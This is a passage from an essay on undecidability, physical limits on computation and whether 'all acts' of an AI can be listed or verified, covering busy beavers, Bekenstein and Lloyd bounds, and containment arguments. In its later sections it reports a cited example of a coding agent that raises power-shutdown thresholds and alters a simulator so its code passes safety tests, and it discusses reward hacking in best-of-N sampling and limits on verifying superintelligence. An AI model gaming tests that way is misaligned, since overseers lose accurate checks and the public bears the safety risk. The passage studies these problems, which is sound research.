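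This limit depends on the axioms. Someone who adds "ZF is consistent" to the axioms can prove in a few lines that the 215-state machine never halts, and most mathematicians believe that ZF is consistent. But the enlarged theory, if it is also consistent, can't settle whether a machine that looks for contradictions in it ever halts. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine of this kind for a much stronger set theory, which assumes that certain extremely large infinite sets exist.

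215 is probably not the smallest such number. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson suggests that ZFC might already be unable to determine the value of S(n) when n is 7, 8 or 9. His explanation for larger machines also shows why one such machine is enough to make the value unprovable. If ZFC could prove the value of S(215), it could also prove that the 215-state machine runs for longer than that, and therefore never halts.

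### Why a correct answer table is no comfort

Computer scientists call a set decidable if some program correctly answers, for every candidate, whether it belongs to the set. Every finite set is decidable, because a program can contain a table of the right answers. For the 215-state machine, either the program that always prints "halts" or the program that always prints "never halts" is correct. For the 608 undecided six-state machines, there are 2<sup>608</sup> possible answer tables, about 10<sup>183</sup>, exactly one of which is entirely correct.

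The question about the gas valve is therefore decidable in the technical sense, as long as there are only finitely many messages. But this means only that a correct table exists, and a verifier needs to know which table that is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Busy Beaver Updates*, makes the same point about someone who has run all the machines of a given size for a long time and noted the longest run so far. That person may have the true busy beaver value, but "you won't know that you know the correct value". Some of the machines still running might halt later, and ruling this out takes a separate proof for each.

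The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, illustrates the difference between having a correct answer and knowing that it is correct. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false. Anyone could have written "never halts" beside that machine years ago and been right, but running the machine could never have confirmed it. We learned that this answer was correct only from the proof announced on 20 November 2026. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compile in the proof checker Lean and that two independently written checkers also accept the proof.

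### Can one program check every other program for harm?

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a checker, Harm(R, D), that returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm people. D can be as complex as the state of the world, so the checker has to take the situation into account, as a verifier does when the robot answers "yes". They prove that no such checker can work for all programs and inputs.

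1. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that is known to harm people.
2. T has no contact with the outside world while it runs, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I.
3. A checker that worked for every program would give the right answer for HaltHarm, and so would tell us whether T halts.
4. Turing proved that no program can tell us this for every T and I.

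The proof requires only one harmful output, whose effect is not in doubt. A fixed output channel therefore doesn't avoid the argument. Even if the system could output only "harm" or "no harm", the checker couldn't always determine whether the program would ever output "harm".

However, the proof depends on the range of programs being infinite. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise this when they discuss busy beavers. They note that it may be possible to decide which machines are busy beavers for a given n, but the complexity of the algorithm needed must grow without limit as n grows. To apply the theorem to a single AI, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, so checking the AI would mean checking every program it might run.

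The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge disputed this conclusion in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that engineers work with particular programs, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also rejects the assumption about superintelligence, since developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary. It accepts that the consequences of a complex program may still be very hard to predict in practice.

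CSER is right that a theorem about all programs doesn't imply that any particular program is impossible to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended) works only for highly restricted programs, and that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics or poverty. They give little support for this. A timer on every program the AI runs, like the one that limited the kitchen robot's deliberation, would be a restriction, but it is hard to see why it would make the AI useless against an epidemic.

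Their definition of containment is also strict, because it requires the controller to block a program if it would do harm and to allow it otherwise. The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious controller that blocks every program it can't prove harmless. That controller would never let a harmful program through but would also block some harmless ones, just as a decider that returns "unknown" fails to settle some machines that never halt.

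But the busy beaver results make CSER's reply less reassuring. The 215-state machine is a particular program, and standard set theory has no proof that it runs for ever. CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort", and the 215-state machine's designers did build it for that purpose. But nobody designed Antihydra, which turned up in a complete list of tiny machines. No one has shown that its behaviour is impossible to predict, but it suggests that particular programs can be extremely hard to verify even if their authors never intended it.

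### What changes when memory is finite?

All these results rely on an endless tape, which no real computer has. A defender of a settled domain can therefore reply that halting is always decidable for a real machine. A machine with n bits of memory can be in only 2<sup>n</sup> different states, if we count everything that affects its behaviour as part of the memory. If a machine with no outside input or random choices hasn't halted after 2<sup>n</sup> steps, it has passed through 2<sup>n</sup> + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one state must have occurred twice. From then on it repeats itself and never halts. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for any Turing machine that returns to an earlier configuration, as Machine 2 does.

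For example, a machine with three bits can hold the numbers from 0 to 7. Suppose that at each step it multiplies its number by 3, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 8, and that it halts if it reaches 6. Starting from 0, it goes through 1, 4 and 5 and returns to 0, so four steps are enough to prove that it will never reach 6.

This proof is sound, and it applies to the computer that controls the gas valve. If that computer has room for 100 tape cells, the 215-state machine has at most 215 × 100 × 2<sup>100</sup> configurations, about 2.7 × 10<sup>34</sup>. Within that many steps, it must halt, repeat a configuration or run out of tape. ZF can settle which of these happens, because a complete record of the run would count as a proof. But the question is now whether the machine finds a contradiction before its memory is full, and if it doesn't, we learn nothing about whether ZF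 is consistent. Someone who only wants to know whether the gas will come on can accept this change, because a real computer with limited memory controls the valve.

However, each additional bit doubles the number of steps a verifier may have to run. At a billion steps per second, the worst-case running time grows as follows.

| Memory | Possible states | Time to run through them all |
|---|---|---|
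| 30 bits | about 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 second |
| 50 bits | about 10<sup>15</sup> | 13 days |
| 70 bits | about 10<sup>21</sup> | 37,000 years |
| 1 kilobyte (8,192 bits) | about 10<sup>2,466</sup> | about 10<sup>2,450</sup> years |

Many programs halt or loop long before this limit, and sometimes a proof can settle the question without running the program. In the five-state project, the loop detector alone settled 97% of the machines. But the finite-memory argument doesn't show which programs these are. It guarantees an answer only if we can run a program all the way to the limit, which is infeasible even with a kilobyte of memory. A language model that can keep 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 in its context has about 17,600 bits, or 2.2 kilobytes, of changeable memory.

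Most AI systems also receive input while they run, so returning to an earlier state no longer proves that they will repeat themselves. The kitchen robot might do something different the second time because its sensor gives a different reading. The method still works if we follow every possible reading. The robot has three bits of memory and a sensor that reports 0 or 1, which gives eight states and sixteen transitions. A verifier can draw all sixteen and see whether any path from the starting state leads to the command "open gripper". This covers runs of any length, because a path that returns to a state can only continue along transitions the verifier has already drawn.

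To check whether that command ever does harm, the verifier must also track the world. One more bit could record whether the gripper is holding a cup, and another whether the floor below is stone. That makes 32 combined states, and the verifier needs correct rules for how each command changes the two new bits. For the robot that answers "yes", the description would have to include the soup, the guest, the neighbour and everything else that could affect what happens to the leftovers. The finite-memory argument would apply only if all of that had finitely many possible states, which depends on physics rather than on the robot's output channel.

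## Does physics leave only finitely many possible acts?

Whether the soup, the guest and the neighbour can be in only finitely many states depends on physics. Physics limits how fast a system can change and how many different states it can be in. According to the physical reply, these two limits prevent an agent from gaining options forever.

### Energy limits speed

In 1998 the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that energy limits how fast any system can change. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least πħ/2E to move from one state to another that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the first. (The constant ħ, Planck's reduced constant, is about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds.) Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second.

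The physicist Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, works out the limit for a computer with a mass of one kilogram.

1. By Einstein's formula E = mc<sup>2</sup>, one kilogram has an energy of about 9.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules.
2. Twice that is 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules.
3. Dividing by πħ, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>−34</sup>, gives 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

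Adding processors doesn't raise this total, because splitting the same energy among a thousand logic gates makes each gate a thousand times slower. Ordinary laptops are far slower than the limit because nearly all their energy stays in the mass of their particles and they use billions of electrons to store one bit. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach the limit, but the physical reply requires only that no system can exceed it.

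### Entropy limits memory

A system's memory depends on how many distinguishable states it can be in, and its entropy grows with the logarithm of that number. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper limit on the entropy of anything that has energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R. Davies's *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe* gives a form of this limit equivalent to S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc, where S is the entropy, k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Dividing by k ln 2 converts the limit into bits, which gives about 2.6 × 10<sup>43</sup> bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius.

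| Region | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| A one-litre sphere with a mass of one kilogram | 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| A sphere one metre in radius around a 50-kilogram robot | 1.3 × 10<sup>45</sup> |
| A sphere one light-day in radius around the Sun and its planets | 1.3 × 10<sup>87</sup> |

Nothing travels faster than light, so when the robot tells a guest that the soup is all vegetables, everything its answer can affect in the next day lies within one light-day of the kitchen. That includes the neighbour who eats the leftovers.

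Davies (2007) gives an argument for the limit in *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound*. If a box held more entropy than the bound allows, we could add matter until it collapsed into a black hole with less entropy than the box had, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Davies still called the bound a conjecture. Hayden and Wang (2023) report in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* that Horacio Casini has since proved a precise version within quantum field theory, the standard theory of particles, though that version doesn't cover gravity.

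### From bits to acts

When a system performs an act, the region around it goes from one state to another. A region of three bits has 8 states, so there are 64 possible pairs of before and after states. A region of m bits has 2<sup>m</sup> states and 2<sup>2m</sup> such pairs.

Davies puts the limit at about 10<sup>122</sup> bits for the largest region that anything on Earth could ever interact with, provided that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. This allows about 10<sup>3×10<sup>121</sup></sup> states, and the number of pairs of states is at most the square of that. If we count sequences of 10<sup>120</sup> changes instead of single changes, the exponent rises to about 3 × 10<sup>241</sup>, but the number is still finite.

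The count covers only states that a measurement can tell apart. The spin of an atomic nucleus can point in any direction, so it has infinitely many quantum states, but a measurement can reliably distinguish only two of them at a time. If a robot turns one spin by 40 degrees and another by 41, no measurement of the two spins can reliably show which is which. Anyone who considers these different acts will reject the count. Goldman would also count one change of state as several acts. The physical reply therefore limits the number of detectable differences an agent can make, and those differences are what a verifier looking for harm needs to know about.

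### Operations since the big bang

Lloyd's later paper, *Computational capacity of the universe*, applies the same limits to the whole region from which light has had time to reach us. The number of operations its matter could have performed since the big bang is roughly (t/t<sub>P</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, where t is the age of the universe and t<sub>P</sub> is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10<sup>−44</sup> seconds. Lloyd puts the total at about 10<sup>120</sup> operations on at most 10<sup>90</sup> bits. He gets the number of bits by imagining all matter turned into radiation, which would maximize its entropy. Including gravity raises the limit to about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, but that figure is provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. The exponents are rough, and Davies's later paper quotes Lloyd's figure as 10<sup>122</sup>. By Lloyd's generous estimate, all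 the computers ever built had performed about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations by 2001.

A language model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has about 8 × 10<sup>121</sup> possible strings of 23 tokens, more than eighty times Lloyd's total. Even at one operation per string, the universe could not have checked them all by now. Any one of them would easily fit in the universe, since even a string of a million tokens takes up only about 2.2 megabytes. The limit on states therefore applies to what an agent could do, while the limit on operations applies to how many of those acts anyone could ever do or consider.

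Unlike the output reply, the physical reply also sets a maximum output length that doesn't depend on a developer's decision. At 17.6 bits per token, a string of more than about 6 × 10<sup>120</sup> tokens would not fit into 10<sup>122</sup> bits.

### Is there a permanent ceiling?

Lloyd's total grows as the universe ages, because light arrives from more distant galaxies and more matter comes within reach. In a universe where matter dominates, doubling the age multiplies the number of operations by four. The total in such a universe is finite at any given date but always higher at some later date, as on Aristotle's view of the natural numbers. A supporter of the argument about actions could accept all of Lloyd's figures and still hold that the growth never has to stop.

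To deny this, the defender needs a limit that holds for all time, and accelerating expansion would provide one. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which makes up about 70% of the energy in the universe. Its nature is unknown, but if its density stays constant, galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the event horizon, recede so fast that no signal we send now will ever reach them. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, calculate that the expansion rate would then settle at about 59 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). We can calculate the number of bits from this rate.

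1. Dividing the speed of light by the expansion rate gives a horizon about 16.6 billion light years away, or 1.57 × 10<sup>26</sup> metres.
2. The entropy of a horizon depends on a quarter of its surface area, which here is 7.7 × 10<sup>52</sup> square metres.
3. Dividing by the square of the Planck length, 2.6 × 10<sup>−70</sup> square metres, and then by ln 2 gives about 4 × 10<sup>122</sup> bits.

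This agrees with Davies's figure of 10<sup>122</sup>. Davies adds that a universe with such a horizon has finitely many states and would return to each of them over an immense time, much as the three-bit machine returned to 0.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, derive a tighter limit on how much information anyone could process in the whole future. They imagine machines that travel outward at almost the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and send it back. Radiation from more than halfway to the horizon would never arrive, which leaves an eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches the returning radiation, so that on average only an eighth of its energy is left. The total energy collected is about 3.5 × 10<sup>67</sup> joules. The horizon gives off faint radiation, which keeps any computer slightly above absolute zero, and at that temperature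 processing each bit takes at least 2.6 × 10<sup>−53</sup> joules. Dividing the total energy by the energy needed per bit gives 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> bits, about a three-hundredth of what the horizon allows.

The energy needed per bit is open to question. Lloyd points out that erasing a bit must release heat but reversible operations need not. He also notes that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation with reversible operations alone. But Krauss and Starkman get the same number by asking how many bits the collected energy could store. A computer with that much memory might run longer than they allow, but it would still have only finitely many states.

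### Does the acceleration last?

Physicists describe dark energy by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its density. If the density is constant, w is always −1. They test for change by fitting the formula w = w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>a</sub>(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Lahav and Shah use w<sub>0</sub> = −0.75 and w<sub>a</sub> = −0.85 as typical results. With those values, w was about −1.18 when the universe was half its present size, and it is −0.75 now.

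The evidence that dark energy is changing combines maps of galaxies, mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, with radiation left over from the early universe and observations of supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness shows how far away they are. In 2025 the combined data favoured changing dark energy at 4.2σ (standard deviations), below the 5σ physicists usually require before they claim a discovery. Improved supernova data have since lowered the figure to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined 2,884 supernovae with the other data and found 3.3σ or 3.1σ, depending on the statistical method, while a Bayesian comparison gave only a weak preference for change. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reports 2.7σ when supernovae are left out.

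Lahav and Shah set out the case for each side. A constant density of dark energy fits each of the three kinds of data separately, but the fits give different amounts of matter. It also implies that the masses of the three kinds of neutrino add up to less than 0.048 electronvolts, whereas laboratory experiments show that the total must be more than 0.058. If dark energy changes over time, the upper limit rises to 0.129, which removes the conflict.

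On the other side, the average value of w is very close to −1, which would be a strange coincidence if w varied. The fits also imply that w was once below −1, which the simplest physical models of changing dark energy do not allow. Some earlier 2σ or 3σ disagreements in cosmology have disappeared with better data. Lahav and Shah compare 3.2σ to odds of about five to one in favour of change, and judge the case "Not Proven".

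Researchers also dispute whether the universe's expansion is accelerating today. In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul argued that it isn't, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects this. Lahav and Shah report that detailed analysis of the supernovae does not support the effect behind such claims. Ferri, Ruchika and Melchiorri (2026), in *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO*, offer an explanation for a similar hint in the DESI data. DESI's measurements start at some distance from us, so estimates of today's acceleration rely on extrapolation. When Ferri and colleagues added nearby supernovae, their estimate again showed acceleration.

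Individual cosmologists disagree sharply about the DESI result. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, November 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by it and reports that George Efstathiou was confident the team had misinterpreted it. The European space telescope Euclid will provide more data, but *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026) gives June 2027 as the date for the measurements cosmologists need.

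If dark energy weakens as in Lahav and Shah's example, matter will dominate again in about six billion years and the expansion rate will fall towards zero. The universe would then have no permanent event horizon, and Lloyd's total could keep growing. But the formula is unreliable for the distant future. When the universe is four times its present size, it gives w = 1.8, more than five times the value for light. The formula summarises past observations, and nobody has derived it from a theory of what dark energy is.

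Whether there is a permanent ceiling is therefore an open empirical question, and a defender should not assume there is one. Many uses of "all acts" don't need it. The limits for the 50-kilogram robot and for everything its answer can affect by tomorrow don't depend on dark energy. The ceiling matters for agents that can keep acquiring matter and for guarantees that cover all later times.

### What exactly does the Bekenstein bound limit?

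Hayden and Wang say that the usual reading of the bound, as a limit on all information, is folklore rather than established fact. They test it by asking how much information one person can send to another. In their model, Alice is at rest and has access to all of space, while Bob accelerates constantly and has access only to part of it. Alice sends a message by creating a particle of one of several species. Because Bob is accelerating, he detects background heat radiation, which acts as noise.

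The number of ordinary bits or qubits (quantum bits) Alice can send has a limit that depends on what Bob can measure, even though nothing restricts how she encodes the message. That limit does not apply to zero-bits, a weaker resource that, roughly speaking, lets Bob test whether a message matches a given candidate but not read it out. However strong the noise, the number of zero-bits Alice can send at a time is the base-two logarithm of the number of species. She can send 10 with 1,024 species and 20 with about a million, so there is no limit if the number of species can grow. When Hayden and Wang restrict Alice's position and energy as well as Bob's, the number of zero-bits is limited too.

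This only slightly weakens the physical reply. The reply needs a limit on differences that someone could detect, and whether a person has an allergic reaction to peanuts doesn't depend on zero-bits. A robot in a kitchen is also a restricted sender, and physicists have found at most a few dozen species of elementary particle. But the result shows that "finite energy in a finite region means finite information" is too simple, and that anyone defending the reply has to specify which information is finite and who is reading it.

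### The limits apply to the surveyor too

The same physics limits anyone who tries to list the acts. A region that holds m bits has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states, so a list that writes out each state in m bits takes up m × 2<sup>m</sup> bits. For three bits this is 24 bits, eight times what the region can hold. A written-out list of a region's states therefore never fits inside the region, and if the region is everything we could ever interact with, we have nowhere else to store the list.

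The physicist Rolf Landauer objected to the kind of "in principle" possibility that a defender may still claim for such a list. In 1967, in a passage that Davies quotes in both papers, he wrote that physics "should not invoke calculative routines that in fact cannot be carried out". Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intellect vast enough to calculate the whole future from the present positions of all particles and the forces on them. On Landauer's view, even that intellect would be limited to the memory and time that the real universe provides.

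Davies uses proteins to show where this would make a difference.

1. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so a chain of n amino acids has 20<sup>n</sup> possible sequences, about 10<sup>1.3n</sup>.
2. If each amino acid can take five orientations, a chain has 5<sup>n</sup> shapes, about 10<sup>0.7n</sup>.
3. Together this makes 10<sup>2n</sup> possible molecules, which is more than 10<sup>120</sup> when n is above 60.
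4. If we ignore the shapes, 10<sup>1.3n</sup> is more than 10<sup>120</sup> when n is above 92.

Real proteins have between about 60 and 1,000 amino acids. Davies concludes that beyond a threshold between 60 and 92 amino acids, nobody can deduce what proteins do from the laws governing their atoms, even in principle. This would leave room for further laws of biology that don't conflict with physics.

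The calculation is weaker than it looks, because the threshold only marks where going through the possibilities one by one becomes impossible, and other methods may still work. Predicting how one protein behaves doesn't require going through all the other sequences, and counting only the shapes of a single chain raises the threshold to about 171 amino acids. Davies also accepts that shortcuts may make the task much smaller, and that real proteins fold far too quickly to be trying every shape. By the same calculation, a robot that chooses among eight commands reaches the threshold with a sequence of 133, which takes about 13 seconds at ten commands a second.

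Landauer's standard creates a problem for the physical reply. Davies infers from it that we can't justify applying the laws of physics in calculations with numbers greater than about 10<sup>122</sup>, but the number of states, 2 to the power of 10<sup>122</sup>, is far greater. A defender of the reply who accepts the standard can't appeal to this number, and one who rejects it needs another account of what "in principle" means. Davies faces the difficulty too, and admits that the derivation of the bound uses quantum field theory, to which the bound should also apply.

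Most physicists reject the standard and treat the laws as exact mathematical relationships that hold whether or not anyone can calculate with them. Davies suggests that a quantum computer could test the standard, because describing a typical entangled state of more than about 400 particles takes more than 10<sup>122</sup> numbers. If the information bound is fundamental, such states might develop errors that no correction could remove. Davies allows an exception for states that a short program can describe, which may include all the states that engineers want to use.

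Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, instead uses computational limits to mark where physics ends. The philosopher Carl Hempel had raised the question of where that boundary lies. If physics is what physicists know now, its boundary is clear but probably in the wrong place, and if it is what they will eventually know, nobody can say where the boundary is. Beenakker proposes that physics covers whatever the universe can compute in its lifetime and that the rest belongs to metaphysics. We could then use present knowledge to set a limit on future physics.

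By this definition, a complete list of an AI's possible acts could belong to metaphysics even though each act is an ordinary physical event. The boundary between physics and metaphysics also depends on cosmology. In a universe dominated by matter, Lloyd's formula allows enough operations to check every string of 23 tokens once the universe is about nine times its present age. Beenakker says that nothing would be metaphysical if the universe could compute without limit, but that most cosmologists expect the total amount of computation to be finite.

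The physicist Lee Smolin asked similar questions about cosmology, adapting them from Kauffman's work on biology and economics. Bacon (2003) summarises them in *Two Kauffman's*. Smolin first asks whether there might be no finite procedure for constructing a theory of the universe's configuration space, the set of all arrangements the theory allows. He then asks whether such a procedure, even if it exists, might take more computation than any computer inside the universe could complete. Given the physical limits, it is very plausible that constructing the set of all acts would take that much computation.

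Bacon doubts this would matter much. Physicists rarely need the whole space, and may be able to use a smaller one that covers the experiments they can perform. A quantum computer can simulate a quantum experiment even though it can't answer every question about the theory behind it. Similarly, a designer can run the kitchen robot and watch what it does without constructing the set of everything it could have done. But Bacon's reply answers Smolin only for people who want to use a theory. A statement about all acts refers to the whole space, including the parts nobody will ever simulate.

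### Wang's paradox

One way to respect Landauer's standard is to let "all acts" range only over acts that someone could actually carry out. The corresponding position in mathematics is strict finitism. Unlike an ordinary finitist, a strict finitist accepts only numbers and proofs that people could construct in practice. Dummett examined this position in his 1975 essay *Wang's Paradox*.

In the paradox, 0 is small, and if a number is small, so is the next one. It follows that every number is small, which is false. The same reasoning applies to calculations. People can carry out a calculation of one step, and if they can carry out a calculation of any given length, they can carry out one that is a step longer. It seems to follow that people could carry out 10<sup>1,000</sup> steps, but Lloyd's limit rules this out.

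Dummett draws a comparison with the heartbeats in a person's childhood. No heartbeat is the last one of childhood, since nobody stops being a child between one beat and the next. But the number of heartbeats has an upper limit. At 90 beats a minute, a child has had about 570 million by the age of twelve, and a billion is safely more than a childhood contains. A collection can therefore have an upper bound but no last member, if a vague word determines what belongs to it. Dummett concluded that vague words of this kind are incoherent, and that strict finitism is untenable because it relies on them.

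An upper bound on the number of possible acts doesn't determine which acts are possible, and this is a problem for the physical reply. The kitchen robot can lift a pot that weighs one kilogram but not one that weighs a tonne, and a single gram never seems to make the difference. If the robot's possible acts formed a definite totality, it would be settled whether lifting a particular heavy pot is one of them. Knowing that there are far fewer than 2 to the power of 10<sup>122</sup> such acts doesn't settle this.

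A defender can avoid the vagueness by choosing a sharp condition, such as every policy that the robot can follow within 1,000 computing steps, or every change between two distinguishable states of the kitchen. But the limit of 1,000 comes from the designer rather than from physics, and no robot could bring about most changes between states of the kitchen. A defender could also follow Williamson, who holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. There would then be a heaviest pot that the robot can lift, exact to the gram, and "every act the robot can carry out" would have a definite range, but no verifier could determine exactly which acts it includes.

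## Does a finite set too large to survey help define an objective?

A designer may be able to list every command the kitchen robot can send, even without being able to say exactly which pots it can lift. If the robot has eight commands and sends between one and five of them, with repeats allowed, there are 37,448 possible strings, and an objective can be defined over those strings instead of over acts. How much this helps depends on whether the objective assigns the right scores to strings that nobody has examined.

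### What a finite set guarantees

Some string must have the highest score. We can find it by comparing the first string with the second, keeping the one with the higher score, comparing that one with the third, and so on. After 37,447 comparisons, no string has a higher score than the one that remains, though others may tie with it. The same reasoning applies to the 10<sup>122</sup> strings of 23 tokens, even though nobody could make that many comparisons.

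An infinite set may have no best member. Suppose the robot can wipe the table any number of times, and n wipes score n/(n + 1). One wipe scores 1/2, two score 2/3 and 999 score 0.999. Each extra wipe raises the score, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. No robot could follow the rule "choose the output with the highest score", although the set of outputs is definite. If the designer sets a limit of a million wipes, the best output is to wipe the table a million times.

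The guarantee therefore comes from the set being finite, not just definite. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) allow for infinitely many policies, so they have to assume that one with the highest expected score exists.

Expected scores are also easier to define with finitely many outcomes, because we only need to multiply each score by its probability and add the results. With infinitely many outcomes, the sum may not have a finite value. If an output has a 1/2 chance of scoring 2, a 1/4 chance of scoring 4, a 1/8 chance of scoring 8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the total. A finite set of outputs doesn't prevent this, because a single output could have infinitely many outcomes. The designer also needs either a finite set of outcomes, which the physical reply is meant to provide, or a limit on how high and low scores can go. Marklund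 and colleagues limit the true value of every outcome to between −1 and 1.

Two designers can also mean the same thing by "all actions". If one means only the four-item menu and the other includes the cupboard, they can agree on every score and still disagree about which action is best. Once both mean the 37,448 strings, any such disagreement must come from the scores. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) rely on a shared set of this kind. They take a language model's possible responses to be all strings of a fixed length, and they judge a method by how far its responses fall short of a better policy's.

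### A score that is wrong about one output

A designer can examine only a small part of a very large set, but a system that maximises the score may choose anything in it. Suppose there are 1,001,000 outputs and the designer has examined 1,000 of them. The score is correct for all of those and for all but one of the other million. The highest correct score is 9.5. The remaining output has a score of 10 but would do 100 points of damage.

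The score is correct for 99.9999% of the outputs, but a full search always selects the harmful one. A search of a random sample of the outputs selects it whenever the sample includes it.

| Outputs searched | Chance of selecting the harmful output |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,001,000 | 100% |

Once the search covers 100,000 outputs, the average result is worse than doing nothing, because a 10% chance of losing 100 points outweighs a 90% chance of gaining at most 9.5. If that one output's score had been too low instead of too high, the search would have passed over it and done no damage. Maximising a score therefore favours outputs whose scores are too high.

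*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three outputs. A language model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across outputs as the model ordinarily produces them, the correlation between score and acceptability is high, about 0.88, but the least acceptable output has the highest score. A designer can look at all three outputs and correct the mistake, but with a million outputs may see it only after the system has acted on it.

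Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and an evaluator, a second model trained to estimate quality, picks the one it scores highest. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N at first and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers stayed high. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation that strong optimisation moves towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

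A designer can correct each overestimate once someone finds it. Marklund and colleagues accept this, but say there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. In their example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so the code still passes. The company could forbid both changes, but the agent would then look for the next best way to raise its score.

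They also prove that, for a very capable agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold, the score it maximises must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. D depends on how far the threshold lies above the typical result of maximising an arbitrary score. The probability p is the highest average chance the agent has of bringing about any single outcome it tries for, where the average is taken over the environments it might be in. If the threshold is 0.5 and the typical result is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must then supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes.

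In this model the sets of policies and outcomes are definite from the start, so the difficulty can't come from an unsettled domain. The model's weakest assumption is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real preferences have patterns, and someone who objects to one broken plate will object to most broken plates. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result for outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the limit would still be very high, but their argument also assumes that all the outcomes in a group are equally easy to bring about. The theorem is better evidence that a precise domain isn't enough to define an objective than it is for any particular number of terabytes.

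### Tic-tac-toe on paper and in the world

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to our intelligence, if it is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and if our knowledge of how it works doesn't let us easily rule out particular events. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we can't predict its strategies in advance. According to the entry *Cognitive uncontainability* on Arbital, a reference website about AI, this usually happens because the agent is more intelligent than we are. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play chess at least as well as it did. But a less capable agent can also surprise us if it searches options that people tend to overlook.

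As a formal game, tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and a person who knows the basic strategy can draw even against a perfect player. A game played in the real world has more possibilities. In Arbital's example, a machine uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists similar options for chess, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referees and swapping pieces when nobody is looking.

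These examples affect the output reply in different ways. A machine that uses its transistors as a radio has an output channel, like the hum of the robot's motors, that the designer failed to list. The bribe doesn't need a new channel if the program can send its opponent a chat message with each move, because every possible bribe is already among the strings it can send. In that case the set of outputs is complete, and the designer's mistake was to score the messages only as moves in a game.

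Yudkowsky also describes strong uncontainability, where an agent uses facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise its solution even if we saw it. People in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces. But a sketch of an air conditioner, without a demonstration or an explanation, would have given them no reason to think the machine would cool anything.

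The sketch belongs to a definite set. If we divide a sheet of paper into a million small squares and make each one black or white, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible drawings. An 11th-century mathematician could have understood that description. At least one of the drawings is a good sketch of an air conditioner, but knowing this would not have helped the viewers pick it out.

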